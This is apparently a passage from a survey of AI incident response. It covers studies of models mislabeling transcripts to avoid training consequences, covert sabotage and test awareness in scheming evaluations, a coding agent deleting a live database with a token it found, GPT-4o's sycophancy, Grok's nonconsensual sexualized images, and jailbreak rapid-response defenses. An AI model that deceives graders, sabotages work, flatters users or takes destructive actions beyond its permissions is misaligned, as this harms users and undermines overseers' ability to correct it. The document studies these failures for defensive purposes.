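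The mislabeling study has the best evidence of a mechanism because its variants differed by only one sentence. Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when told that transcripts labeled "non-compliant" would be used to discourage the behavior in them, and 3.3% of the time when told this about transcripts labeled "compliant". The transcripts and the correct label were the same in both cases, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference.

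Claude Mythos Preview mislabeled 85.6% of cases with the original sentence and 27.8% without it, so the sentence was not the only cause. Some models were also treating an ethical refusal as compliance with a higher rule. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's errors from 85.6% to 6.7%, though the model then gave no valid label in most of the remaining cases.

Lynch and colleagues also tried a more distant variant, in which the Petri auditor had to label the model it had just audited. With the original consequence, auditors running on Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs, while those running on GPT-5.4 never did. When the consequence was reversed, no auditor gave a wrong label in 30 runs across three models. These results support the mechanism. They are also a reason for caution when using one model to investigate another, because the investigator may share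 the fault.

### Two reasons to distrust the rates

Lynch and colleagues adjusted their scenarios until they found failures. They developed the sabotage scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody searched for its weak points. Rates also depended heavily on the details of a scenario. For example, Opus 4.5 leaked more often in earlier versions of the whistleblowing scenario, which had a more active human go-between, than in the version they finally measured.

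SchemeArena has a more formal version of this problem, because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model's run showed scheming. If four models each tried a large set of scenarios once, and every scenario had a true failure rate of 2%, this rule would keep about 8% of the scenarios, and the models would have failed in about 26% of the runs on those. New runs on the same scenarios would bring the rate back to 2%. Real scenarios differ in difficulty, so new runs would remove the effect of luck, but the scenarios kept would still be harder than ordinary use. Such a collection is fine for comparing features within a scenario, but it is a poor guide to how often customers will see the failure.

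Less aggressive searches can find much less scheming. In an Alignment Forum summary of a March 2026 study, Elstner reports almost no scheming at baseline in four realistic settings. The highest rate was 3%, for one model in one setting. Prompts designed to provoke scheming could produce high rates, but text taken from the prompts of real agent products rarely did.

The other problem is that a model may recognize a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to support a conclusion. Lynch and colleagues chose main examples in which the model did not mention a test, but a model can recognize one without saying so. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being tested, its blackmail rate in the original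 scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. A developer who sees a known failure disappear from a known test should therefore try some variants that look nothing like that test.

### When someone else's incident is also yours

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when some credentials did not match, and it decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway, the company that hosted the data, a single command that deleted the data in nine seconds.

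PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete live data. Railway's API required no confirmation, and the backups became unavailable along with the database. The next morning, rental customers arrived at businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Railway recovered the missing data a few days later, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

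Many readers concluded that Crane had been a fool. Surfing Complexity's *Flipping the bozo bit on flips the learning off* calls this reaction *distancing through differencing*, a term that the safety researchers Richard Cook and David Woods introduced in 2006. People focus on how the victims of an accident differ from themselves and decide that the same thing could not happen to them. Cook and Woods studied a chemical fire at an American factory. Its staff already knew about a similar fire at one of the company's overseas plants, but had blamed it on less skilled and less careful workers there. After the American fire, workers on another shift blamed it on the lower skills of the shift that had been on duty.

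The habit has continued since PocketOS. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that an agent running in Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds in September 2026, and that Reddit users again blamed the owner.

A more useful response is to look for shared conditions. After the PocketOS deletion, any company that uses coding agents could ask:

- Can our agents read files that contain access tokens?
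- Could any of those tokens delete live data?
- Does a deletion requested by a program get the same delay or confirmation as one requested by a person?
- Would the backups survive?

A company that learned only the most visible lesson of the Replit deletion, to separate test and live databases, could still have had an incident like the one at PocketOS. PocketOS had a separate test environment, but the token worked in both the test and live environments. A lesson about the mechanism, that an agent should not have the authority to destroy live data by itself, would have covered both incidents.

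Like the patches to Windows and Chromium, Railway's safeguard covered one route to the harm and left another open. Its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes how Railway extended the delay to the API and to backups.

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab disagreed, writing that tokens with narrower authority existed but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Either account gives another hosting company reason to check how much authority its own customers' tokens have by default.

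Different organizations should also generalize in different directions. Crane wanted the whole industry to require confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, and to stop relying on a system prompt as the only safeguard. Prisma, which makes database tools and had no part in the incident, removed its reset command. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, calls such deletions failures of tools and not of agents. That view is sensible for a toolmaker, which can change only the tool, but it would be a poor conclusion for a model developer, because this agent guessed that its command would affect only the test environment and may guess just as badly with a different tool.

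### The case for calling an incident local

Treating every incident as one's own would be impractical. If one engineer spent a week on each incident that the AI Incident Database added in three months of 2026, the work would take almost three years. Safeguards also accumulate, and a company that adds an approval step after every news story will soon have staff who approve everything without reading it.

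Some differences do matter. If an agent fails only under a prompt designed to provoke the failure, a company that controls its own prompts can reasonably give the case low priority. If the fault is in one vendor's old interface, companies that use another vendor may not need to act once they have checked for an equivalent fault.

The difference should be specific, connected to the cause, and something the company has verified. "Our agents hold no credentials that can delete live data, and we tested this last week" meets all three conditions, while "We're more careful than they were" meets none. Shared conditions deserve the same care. In an NRC example, fire-protection staff at a nuclear plant took an error in an emergency cooling system seriously because their own system used the same method of tagging and aligning equipment. The systems had different purposes and staff, but neither difference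 was related to the cause.

A judgment that an incident is local can also become outdated. If the clinic's agent can only suggest changes for staff to make, its developer can probably set the PocketOS deletion aside, with a note to reconsider it before anyone gives the agent permission to edit records.

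## Choosing a repair for a deployed model

The clinic's developer has found that its agent treats blank fields as permission to go ahead. The developer could remove the agent's ability to cancel appointments, tell it in the system prompt to ask about blanks, put a filter in front of the booking software, go back to last month's model, or train the model on cases in which asking was correct. Removing the ability to cancel would take an afternoon and would have kept the heart scan from being cancelled, but it wouldn't address the prescription with the blank allergy field.

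*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early framework for this choice, sorts a developer's options into five groups: restricting who can use the model, limiting how often they can use it, restricting its capabilities or features, restricting what people may use it for, and shutting it down. Developers can combine these, for example by letting hospitals and power companies keep a model while moving everyone else to an older one.

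Limits on users or on how often they can use a model reduce exposure without making each request safer. If one request in 10,000 does harm, halving the requests halves the harm. This helps against spam, where the damage adds up slowly, but does little when a single event would be a catastrophe.

### Seven kinds of repair

The other options change what the system does. The times below are rough, and depend heavily on how well the developer has prepared.

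| Repair | Speed | Breadth | Undoing it | Main side effect | Does it remove the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a feature | Minutes to hours | Everything the feature does | Easy | Customers lose the good uses too | No |
| Roll back to an earlier model | About a day for ChatGPT | Every change since that version | Easy while both versions exist | Improvements disappear and old faults return | Only if a later change introduced it |
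| Change the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Every conversation in that product | Easy | Unrelated behavior can shift | Only if the prompt was the cause |
| Add a filter | Hours to weeks | Whatever the filter recognizes | Easy | Some harmless requests fail | No |
| Cut permissions or tools | Hours to days | Every action that needs them | Easy | More work for people | Only if excess access was the cause |
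| Fine-tune or edit the weights | Days to weeks | Hard to predict | Easy if the developer kept the old weights | Behavior that nobody tested can change | Sometimes |
| Retrain | Weeks to months | Potentially all behavior | Slow, unless the old model is still available | High cost and possible new faults | If the developer has found the cause in training |

Removing a permission works whatever the model's reasons were. If the clinic's agent cannot cancel appointments, it doesn't matter whether it misread the blank field or ignored it. But this only helps with actions that require a permission, and a chatbot doesn't need one to flatter people.

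A new line in the system prompt works only if the model follows it and the product uses that prompt, as OpenAI's ban on goblins in Codex illustrated. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, though perhaps less than people hope. O'Brien and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training models to refuse, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the capability behind them. A different request may still elicit that capability.

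### Containment and lasting repair

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish *containment*, which limits the spread of harm from an incident, from *remediation*, which fixes the underlying problem. In their example, someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen. Disabling that person's account may contain the incident, unless the design is already circulating. Even if that contains the incident, the developer still has to stop the model from helping the next person, which may take months of work on the model.

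Containment and lasting repair are separate decisions because they need different evidence. To contain the clinic's problem, the developer only has to know that the harm occurs through the cancel button. A lasting repair requires a diagnosis, and tests to check that the repair hasn't broken something else. Waiting for the diagnosis before doing anything exposes more patients to the fault, but a developer who settles for containment may never find out about the prescriptions. Containment can even hide the fault, because the logs will contain no more wrong cancellations once the cancel button is disabled. It helps to give every containment measure an owner and a review date.

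Containment is much faster if the company has made some decisions in advance. O'Brien and colleagues recommend setting thresholds for action, agreeing on fallbacks with customers, and writing down who may act alone. In one of their hypothetical emergencies, the head of the night security team shuts down a model while the chief executive is asleep, because the playbook allows it. They also suggest adding exceptions to contracts that guarantee customers a minimum uptime, since a company bound by such a guarantee might bring back a dangerous model too soon.

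Shutting down a model also gets harder as other businesses come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either.

### What a developer cannot recall

O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework to models that people use through an interface the developer controls. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, other people can run the model on their own machines. The developer can no longer change the prompt those copies use, add a filter to them or shut them down. It can publish a repaired version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

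Cloud companies retain some control, because running a large model for many users usually requires a data center. A cloud company could identify the customer behind a harmful deployment and cut off that customer's service, but only after someone traces the harm to that cloud company. Cutting off service also can't stop a model small enough to run on its user's own equipment.

Public weights can also affect other developers. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, people use a leaked model to develop attacks on the filters of a different company's model. That company cannot fix the vulnerabilities fast enough and has to withdraw its product.

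For open models, the important containment decisions come before release. A developer that keeps its weights private can withdraw the model later, but not the text and images the model has already produced.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to please its users at the expense of honest or sensible answers. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

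Before launch, the update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an *A/B test*, which compares two versions on real users, seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company went ahead because the users' response was positive, and later said this was "the wrong call".

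Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers. The A/B test was also a poor check on this update because OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests counted the same ratings. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore do well on them. The testers' unease was vague, but it was more independent evidence.

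Even allowing for hindsight, OpenAI had reason to check for sycophancy when the testers reported that something was off. It had been discussing the problem in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. The prompt change was a sensible way to contain the harm because it took effect at least a day before the rollback was complete, and a day is a long time for a product of that size.

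The rollback removed the whole update, including its improvements to memory and its fresher data. The restored version hadn't been tested for sycophancy before its launch either. OpenAI called this version "more balanced", but neither post gives a sycophancy rate for either version, so readers can't tell how much the rollback reduced sycophancy.

OpenAI's first explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, still an "early assessment", was that several changes had each looked beneficial separately but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In some cases the model's memory of a user also made it more sycophantic, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory did so in general.

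OpenAI put the model with the combined changes through its usual launch checks, but none of those checks measured sycophancy.

The company promised several changes to its launches:

- Sycophancy tests would become part of the launch process.
- Problems with personality, honesty or reliability could block a launch even when the numbers looked good.
- Volunteers would try some models in an early "alpha" phase.
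- Hands-on testing would carry more weight in the final decision.
- Release notes would explain even small updates and their known limitations.

The sycophancy tests should catch a repeat of this incident. Letting testers' judgment block a launch is more likely to catch the next unfamiliar problem, because nobody has to name the fault in advance. It will also delay some good models, and the promise to let testers block a launch will be hardest to keep when a tester has only a bad feeling and every metric looks good.

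### Grok's failures in 2025 and 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which can also post replies and images publicly on the social network X. Grok had three major failures in nine months.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt for Grok's replies on X, according to Gizmodo. Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change that had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that xAI reversed the change and promised that employees would no longer be able to edit the prompt without review. xAI had already blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February,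 according to The Decoder (2025).

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a code update the night before had brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI tested Grok with parts of the prompt removed and identified the lines responsible, which instructed Grok not to fear offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. These instructions led Grok to copy the views of extremist posts in the same thread. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

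The experiments make this explanation fairly credible, but it may not be complete. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend to encourage "politically incorrect" claims. The company removed that instruction on July 8, according to *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (Michigan Public, 2025). On July 12, Musk wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model (quoted in Maginative, 2025). Both explanations could be right, if the prompt triggered behavior that the model had learned in pretraining. In that case, deleting the lines would remove the trigger, but another prompt could still set off the same behavior.

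In January 2026, users discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs on request. In a 24-hour analysis, the researcher Genevieve Oh found that its account on X was posting about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, compared with an average of 79 on five other leading sites for such images. xAI's first response, on January 9, was to limit image generation to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, this was a user restriction, which makes sense when a few people are abusing a system that otherwise behaves well. But Grok was complying with almost anyone who asked, and one victim said that many of the accounts targeting her already belonged to verified users.

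On January 14, X announced a broader repair (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). The Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, and X would block the generation of such images wherever they were illegal. xAI called the affair an "isolated" lapse, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026).

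Nine Reuters reporters then tested the repair with photographs of themselves and one another, often telling Grok that the person had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports the results. The public account had improved, but the separate chatbot produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month. The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of progress, because a gap at least that large would appear at least 10% of the time if nothing had changed. Some of the apparent refusals were error messages or pictures of other people. Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of the 24 cases where it did not comply. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request.

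Like Railway, xAI had blocked the most visible route to the harm but left another open. Old images were also a problem. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform.

### One problem or three?

The three failures had different immediate causes, so one way to judge whether they belong together is to compare the safeguards that would have prevented each.

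| Safeguard | May 2025 | July 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every prompt edit | Yes, if nobody could get around it | Perhaps not, since the old instructions arrived through a code update | No |
| A short set of ordinary questions before any change goes live | Very likely | Perhaps | No |
| Tests with hostile threads and abusive requests | Perhaps | Very likely | Only if they included photo editing |
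| A safety team that can block a release | Only if the change had to pass through it | Likely | Likely |

The May and July incidents look like the same problem. In both, new instructions reached a bot that posts in public, and nobody first checked what the bot would do with them. After May, xAI tightened its review of prompt edits, but testing the bot after any change that could affect its prompt would have been safer. The January incident was a different failure, because a product feature lacked a safeguard that its competitors had.

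An organizational weakness plausibly links all three incidents. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while an estimated 83.5 million people used Grok each month by the end of the year. X's three annual risk reports to the European Union never assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Some of this evidence is secondhand, and a determined critic can find an organizational weakness behind any three incidents. But a team of three would have struggled to test every prompt change, let alone a new image editor, and the rivals' refusals show that existing technology could have prevented the January failure.

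So there were two mechanisms and probably one organizational weakness, and a larger safety team would have helped more than another review rule. Outsiders are now trying to force a lasting repair. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court in July 2026 to order permanent safeguards in Grok. In October, the British media regulator's investigation reached the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

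### The case against patching after each failure

OpenAI and xAI both waited for a harm and then repaired what had caused it. In *Position*, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) accept this approach for emergencies but argue against it as the main way to maintain an AI system. They want developers to start from a list of what the system has to do, identify which requirement each failure falls under, and improve how the system meets that whole requirement. For example, if a self-driving car hits a parked firetruck, its developer should work on stopping for public service vehicles in general.

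Their own example is weaker than it appears. They contrast a fatal crash into a firetruck in 2023 with a 2025 failure to stop for a school bus, in which the car knocked down child-sized dummies. They attribute both to the same system and infer from a lack of later firetruck crashes that the developer patched the system only for firetrucks. But the news headlines they cite name Autopilot in the first case and FSD, another Tesla driving system, in the second.

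The mathematical argument is better. Suppose a deployed model fails in M different scenarios. In each round, the developer meets one of the M at random and, if it is still unfixed, repairs it with probability p. When s scenarios remain, the chance of removing one in a given round is p·s/M, so the average wait is M/(p·s) rounds. Adding up the waits from s = M down to s = 1 gives the expected time to fix everything:

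(M/p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

If the M scenarios come from K causes of equal size, and each broad repair removes a whole cause with probability q, the same reasoning gives

(K/q) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K)

Suppose a model fails in 1,000 scenarios with 50 causes, and a narrow patch works 90% of the time but a broad repair only 30%. Fixing every scenario takes about 8,300 rounds on average with narrow patches and about 750 with broad repairs. The first 500 narrow fixes take only about 770 rounds, but the last one alone takes 1,100 because the developer has to wait for a rare event, which for a car could be a death.

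In this example, broad repair would be faster as long as it worked at least 3% as often as a narrow patch. This advantage depends on the failures sharing causes. If the 1,000 scenarios had 900 causes, broad repair would have to work about 89% as often. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and that reactive fixes may be enough when the possible errors are few and easy to list.

Their model leaves out two things that matter after a first incident. It has no penalty for a repair that is too broad, so a car that stopped for every parked vehicle would count as a success. It also assumes that the developer can correctly identify the cause of each failure, which is usually the hardest part.

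The most serious objection is that tests written in advance cannot cover harms that nobody foresaw. Chang and colleagues would use language models to help extract the list of requirements from documents such as driving handbooks. This works reasonably well for driving, where people have been writing down the rules for a century. No comparable handbook exists for a general chatbot, and its uses keep changing. OpenAI writes that "we can't predict every issue" and that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. A list from 2024 could easily have given that use too little weight.

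The objection is correct, but it excuses fewer failures than developers might like. OpenAI's own Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, and Grok's competitors already refused to undress people, so testing for either would have required no foresight. But a checklist probably would not have included the message board on OpenAI's package server. To catch harms of that kind, a developer needs people who use the system without a checklist and have the authority to delay a launch. In April 2025 OpenAI's testers had no test for sycophancy, but some of them still noticed that something was wrong.

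## Whether filters and patches built from a few examples stop related failures

Suppose the clinic's developer adds a rule to the booking software that stops the agent from canceling any appointment whose "confirmed" field is blank. The rule will pass a replay of the incident because the developer wrote it to fit that incident. Only the other variants can show whether the rule is too narrow or too broad.

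Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, provide most of what a better test needs. They repaired image classifiers that made mistakes because of faulty training data. They used half of the misclassified test images to find the training examples responsible, and the other half to see whether removing those examples also fixed mistakes not used in the repair. They also checked whether the repair had caused errors on images the classifier originally got right.

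| Cases to test | Example from the clinic | Term in Tanno and colleagues | What a wrong result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | The canceled heart scan | Observed failure | The repair doesn't work |
| Near variants | Another patient's scan, with the request reworded | Held-out failure | The repair fits only the original case |
| Far variants | A prescription refill with a blank allergy field | None | The repair misses the shared cause |
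| Cases that worked before | A patient canceling her own appointment | Remaining case | The repair is too broad |

The booking rule would pass on both scans and fail on the prescription and the patient's own cancellation.

Tanno and colleagues call a repair *efficient* if it needs only a few observed failures to fix the others, which matters a lot after a first incident.

When testers check whether a repair broke cases that worked before, it helps to rerun the unrepaired agent on them too, as a control. Testers chose these cases because the agent had succeeded on them, so their score starts at 100% and can only fall. If the agent handles each case correctly 90% of the time, its score would drop by about ten points on a rerun even without a repair.

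### One example of each attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment on this question. They studied *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to produce harmful material its developer trained it to refuse. Because nobody had built a defense that resists every jailbreak, they asked how much a developer could achieve by reacting quickly to the first few.

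They used six families of attack and three target models: GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each model sat behind a *guard classifier*, a separate model that decides whether to block an input. The experiment had four steps:

1. Give the defense one successful attack from each family.
2. Have a language model write about 1,000 variants per family, each imitating the observed attack but asking for something different.
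3. Build the defense from these variants and a set of harmless requests.
4. Test it on new attacks from the same families, on altered versions of those attacks, and on other harmless requests.

New attacks similar to the examples behind the repair are called *in-distribution*, and the altered versions, which differ in kind, are called *out-of-distribution*. For each family, the training set and the two test sets used separate lists of 100 harmful requests, so a defense could not succeed by memorizing topics.

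| Defense | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | Retrains the guard classifier on the variants | Best on both kinds of attack |
| Text patterns | Blocks prompts that match patterns written by a language model | Strong on the same kind, much weaker on altered attacks |
| Embedding classifier | Turns each prompt into numbers and fits a simple classifier | Also much weaker on altered attacks |
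| Guard with examples | Shows the guard the five most similar known attacks | Lost less on altered attacks than the text patterns did |
| Defensive suffix | Adds a reminder to the user's prompt | Sometimes did better on altered attacks |

The fine-tuned guard cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the same kind of attack and more than 15 on altered attacks. Text patterns cut it by a factor of more than 15 on the same kind of attack and fell well behind the guard only on altered attacks. A developer who tested only near variants could reasonably have chosen text patterns, since they are easier to inspect than a neural network.

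The most likely reason is that text patterns match wording, which changes when an attack is altered. A guard classifier already represents much of what a prompt means, so training it on 1,000 prompts that share a strategy but ask for different things can teach it the strategy. The results fit this explanation. The fine-tuned guard let through 12% of attacks across both test sets when trained without variants, and about 1.3% when trained with 1,000 per family. Peng and colleagues kept the amount of training data equal by repeating the observed attacks, so the improvement came from variety. With text patterns, the same variants only cut the attack success rate by about half.

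The *benign refusal rate* is the share of harmless requests that a system refuses or blocks. All five defenses raised it, by an amount Peng and colleagues consider acceptable, and the fine-tuned guard raised it least. But the test was fairly easy, because the researchers adjusted the guard's threshold to keep the refusal rate steady on the training data, and both the training and test requests came from WildChat. This collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, with inappropriate content removed, probably contains few harmless requests that look dangerous. Some of the generated "attacks" were also harmless, such as a request for help making a community warning device from household items, and training a guard to block them could teach it to block other harmless requests.

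All the altered attacks also belonged to the six families used to build the defenses, so the experiment provides little evidence about attacks from other families. Even within a known family, a 15-fold reduction may not stop a determined person. If altered attacks succeeded 60% of the time before the repair, 4% would still succeed afterwards, and someone who made 25 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

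Rapid response also depends on the developer noticing the attack soon. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognize a successful jailbreak by reviewing the output after the user has received it. If an attack succeeds 50 times a day and nobody notices for a month, even a perfect repair comes after about 1,500 successes. That may be tolerable for mild harms, but Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single answer could do substantial damage.

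### A guard that keeps retraining

Later work has tried to make this experiment routine. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) flags prompts that look unusual and retrains on them. The paper reported that an existing guard, LlamaGuard-8B, blocked 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts but did far worse on jailbreaks that were not in its training data.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. When staff confirm that a new threat is getting past the company's guard model, they supply at least 30 examples. Language models use these to write about 4,000 training examples, both harmful and harmless. The system keeps the most useful ones, adds them to the examples from earlier threats and trains a new guard on the combined set. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, while the old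 manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over the remaining one, an attack in a language that the models writing the examples handled poorly.

The published scores cover six of these threats and show how far each repair generalized. Three of the threats were new ways of disguising harmful requests, and three were new kinds of harmful content in ordinary language. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when the guard misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones.

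| Threat, in order of repair | Before any repair | After repairs for earlier threats | After its own repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise A | 72.7 | No earlier repairs | 96.7 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Physically dangerous misinformation | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Disguise B | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Disguise C | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

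For the five threats that came after repairs for other threats, those earlier repairs raised the score by about 7 points on average, while the threat's own repair added about 36. Training the guard on one threat could fail to help even with another that sounds similar. After it was trained on false territorial claims, its score on dangerous misinformation went from 71.3 to 70.0, although a person might well classify both as misinformation.

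Transfer within a threat was much better. Ming and colleagues also tested the guard on versions of the three disguises that they had reproduced from published research and kept out of training. The repair for each disguise raised the guard's score on these versions, from 74.8 to 94.0, from 88.6 to 98.0 and from 77.3 to 92.4. These scores are better evidence than the last column of the table, because the system releases a guard only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat.

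The harmless examples were an important part of the training. Most of those for a new disguise were ordinary requests in the same disguise, and all of those for a new kind of content were legitimate questions on the same subject, such as requests for material discouraging gambling. The original guard blocked 67% of harmless requests that used disguise B, and the repaired guard blocked less than 2%.

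In the same comparison, *AdaptiveGuard* scored above 92 on all three disguises but only 18.8 on false territorial claims. Text containing these claims looks ordinary, so the detector never triggered a repair. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) also found uneven transfer to unseen attacks, and suggests that similar meaning may matter more than similar surface structure.

### Patches to the software around an agent

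A jailbreak filter wouldn't have helped the clinic, because there was no attack. The agent's developer would probably patch its harness instead. In *Harness-R1*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to write such patches, then tested whether a few failures were enough to produce a patch that helps elsewhere.

The agent worked in three simulated environments: online shopping, household chores and database queries. For each environment, the patch-writing model saw ten failures and wrote one patch. The team then ran the patched agent on the other 1,270 tasks, and repeated the procedure with three different sets of failures. Two much larger general-purpose models also wrote patches from the same failures.

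| Patch writer | Change on the batches that supplied the failures | Change on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Harness-R1 | +10.1 points | +8.9 ± 1.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4 points | −0.4 ± 3.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +1.4 points | −4.3 ± 2.5 points |

The middle column pools results from a separate experiment, so the two columns are only roughly comparable. Still, patches from the larger models seemed to help slightly on familiar tasks but not on new ones. With only three repetitions, neither of the negative averages is clearly different from zero. Shao and colleagues did not report results on unseen tasks for GLM-5.2 or GPT-5.5, whose patches had done better in the other experiment.

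The difference probably comes from how *Harness-R1* learned. During training, the team installed each proposed patch, reran the agent on the whole batch of tasks and rewarded the change in performance. The batch included tasks the agent had originally completed, so a patch that fixed one task but broke two others was penalized. The larger models got no feedback on their patches. In one case, a general-purpose model gave a plausible diagnosis but wrote code that lowered the success rate.

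Developers can use the same rerunning method without training a special model, by generating several patches and keeping the one that works best. They then need to test that patch on unseen cases, because its top score will partly reflect luck. They should also check how many tasks the patch breaks, as well as the average gain. A gain of 8.9 points could mean that a patch fixed about 12% of tasks and broke about 3%, which would be acceptable for shopping but perhaps not for prescriptions.

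### Learning from a robot's failures

A robot's failed attempt shows that something went wrong but not what the robot should have done. In *FailPatch*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an obvious way of using such failures. They labeled every action in a failed attempt as part of a failure and retrained the robot's control model, and its success rate on four simulated tasks fell from 49.5% to 40.75%. Many of the actions labeled this way were good ones that the robot took before anything went wrong.

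*FailPatch* first uses a vision-language model to find the moment when each attempt began to go wrong. It then adds a small component that adjusts the robot's behavior around such moments and otherwise leaves the original model alone.

| Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The same simulated tasks | 49.5% | 60.5% |
| Simulated tasks with altered lighting, backgrounds and clutter | 28.0% | 37.5% |
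| Three tasks on a real robot | 41.1% | 57.8% |

In simulation, most of the improvement remained when the surroundings changed. Yu and colleagues collected new failures for the real robot, so that result shows that the method works on hardware, but not that a repair made in simulation also works on a real robot. They did not test whether a repair for stacking bowls helps with an unrelated task.

These results used 50 failures per task, along with 50 successes and a set of demonstrations. The success rate in simulation was 49.25% using no failures, 53.0% using ten, and 58.5% using 30. The difference between none and ten could be due to chance. A single failure would probably be too little for this method.

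### Fine-tuning on one example

Some repairs to a model's weights work from a single example. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) began with models that normally refuse most harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmful answers, which undid nearly all of their refusal training. They then fine-tuned each model on one refusal, a short reply declining to explain how to bypass security checks.

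| Model | Harmful requests answered originally | After harmful fine-tuning | After one refusal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
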